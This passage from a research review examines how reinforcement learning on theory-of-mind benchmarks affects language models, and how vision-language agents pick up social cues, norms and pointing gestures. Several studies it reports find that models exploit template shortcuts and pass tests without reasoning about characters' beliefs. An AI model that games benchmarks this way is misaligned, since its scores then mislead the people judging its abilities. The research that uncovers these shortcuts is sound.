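| ExploreToM, used in training | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM, held out | 59.2% | 56.9% to 61.8% |

(The first three rows show models trained on that collection alone. The last row gives the range for all seven.)

The held-out test had about 600 questions, so the researchers could have missed an improvement of two or three points, but not one as large as those in training. In one case, training on ExploreToM lowered the model's score on FANToM, a different test, from 27.0% to 14.5%.

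The model also did better on harder questions than on easy ones. After training on questions with up to three nested beliefs, it scored 94.2% on questions with four ("A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks...") but only 73.3% on questions with one. Sarangi and Salam suspect it had learned a pattern in the template that generates the stories. For instance, the more characters there are in a question, the more likely one of them left early, so the object's first location might be a good guess.

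Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found more transfer. They trained models of the same family on HiToM-style and ExploreToM stories and tested them on another collection, ToMi. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's score from 54.7% to 74.0%, compared with 62.0% for GPT-4o. But a copy trained only to reproduce correct answers, without reasoning, reached 80.9%. A smaller model's HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2% while its responses became 88% shorter. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to pass these tests without working through the characters' beliefs.

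The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The questions in ToMi and HiToM mostly concern objects that someone has moved, while OpenToM uses longer narratives and different kinds of question. A rule that works for questions about moved objects in one dataset could well work in the other. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* supports this explanation with models trained from scratch on artificial data, so that the researchers knew everything the models had seen. GRPO improved performance on new tasks only when these overlapped strongly with the training tasks.

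Some newer work changes what earns the reward. *ZenGen* (2026) describes a method that also rewards steps in the reasoning, because a model can reach the correct answer without reasoning well about the people involved. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, set the reward without using correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model proposes observations that would favour one answer over another, such as a tone of voice that contradicts friendly words, and checks whether the example contains them. The answer with the most support earns the reward.

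This training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 55.3% to 58.5% on questions about people's intentions and from 44.7% to 75.4% on a test about their preferences, averaged over three seeds. The judge is an earlier version of the same model, so much of the improvement probably comes from knowledge it gained in pretraining. These scores are for new examples from the benchmarks used in training, so they are more like results from a test with new room layouts than from one with new objects.

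### Cues that nobody mentions

A question such as "Which object is the person looking at?" identifies the relevant cue for the model, but an agent in a room has to notice by itself which cue matters. One possible explanation for the result of the doors test was that the agents registered the pointing but had no reason to treat it as relevant.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar difficulty with social norms. It placed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes, each with an everyday goal that the model could reach while following or breaking a social norm. For example, it could cross a road at the crosswalk or elsewhere. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of cases but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did better when the prompt mentioned a general category such as traffic rules, and better still when it stated the rule.

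The researchers also found that describing the relevant objects in the scene to Gemini 3 Pro improved its behaviour more than giving it a list of general social rules. The model seems to have already learned many of the rules but failed to detect when they applied. A vision-language model that can identify where someone is pointing might similarly fail to respond to the gesture while searching for an apple.

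For *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) recorded 106 encounters between café visitors and a rubbish-bin robot that a researcher secretly steered. They then designed a system that uses simple detectors to watch for a shift in someone's gaze or for the robot coming within 1.2 metres of a person. Only then does a vision-language model examine the video and decide whether the robot should approach. This reduced the number of times the system consulted the model from 487 to 129, but the researchers, not the model, decided which behaviour deserved attention. They evaluated the system on recordings, so its decisions did not affect how people reacted.

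### Generality and new shortcuts

*The SocialAI school* suggests that language models might help agents generalise where its own agents failed to, and some evidence supports this. The pointing agents had only five kinds of object to learn a general rule from, while pretraining covers thousands. Qwen3-VL's success with pointing hands is hard to explain as a set of separate habits rather than a general rule. The study by Ong and colleagues also suggests that pretrained models have social knowledge they do not fully use, and that training with rewards can get them to use more of it.

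The evidence for new shortcuts is stronger than the evidence that vision-language models follow the direction of a finger. This is mainly because Zhang and colleagues separated two cues that normally agree and found that the models followed the wrong one. No comparable control supports the claim about finger direction. The theory-of-mind studies suggest that reward training can add other shortcuts.

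Both views could be right, because a shortcut can be very general. Looking where the head is facing works with cups, doors and machines that the model has never seen. A pretrained agent might therefore pass the two-door test easily but still go to the wrong door when the peer faces one and points at the other. Reward training would not correct this error if the peer always faced the object it pointed at during training, because following the head would earn as many apples as following the arm.
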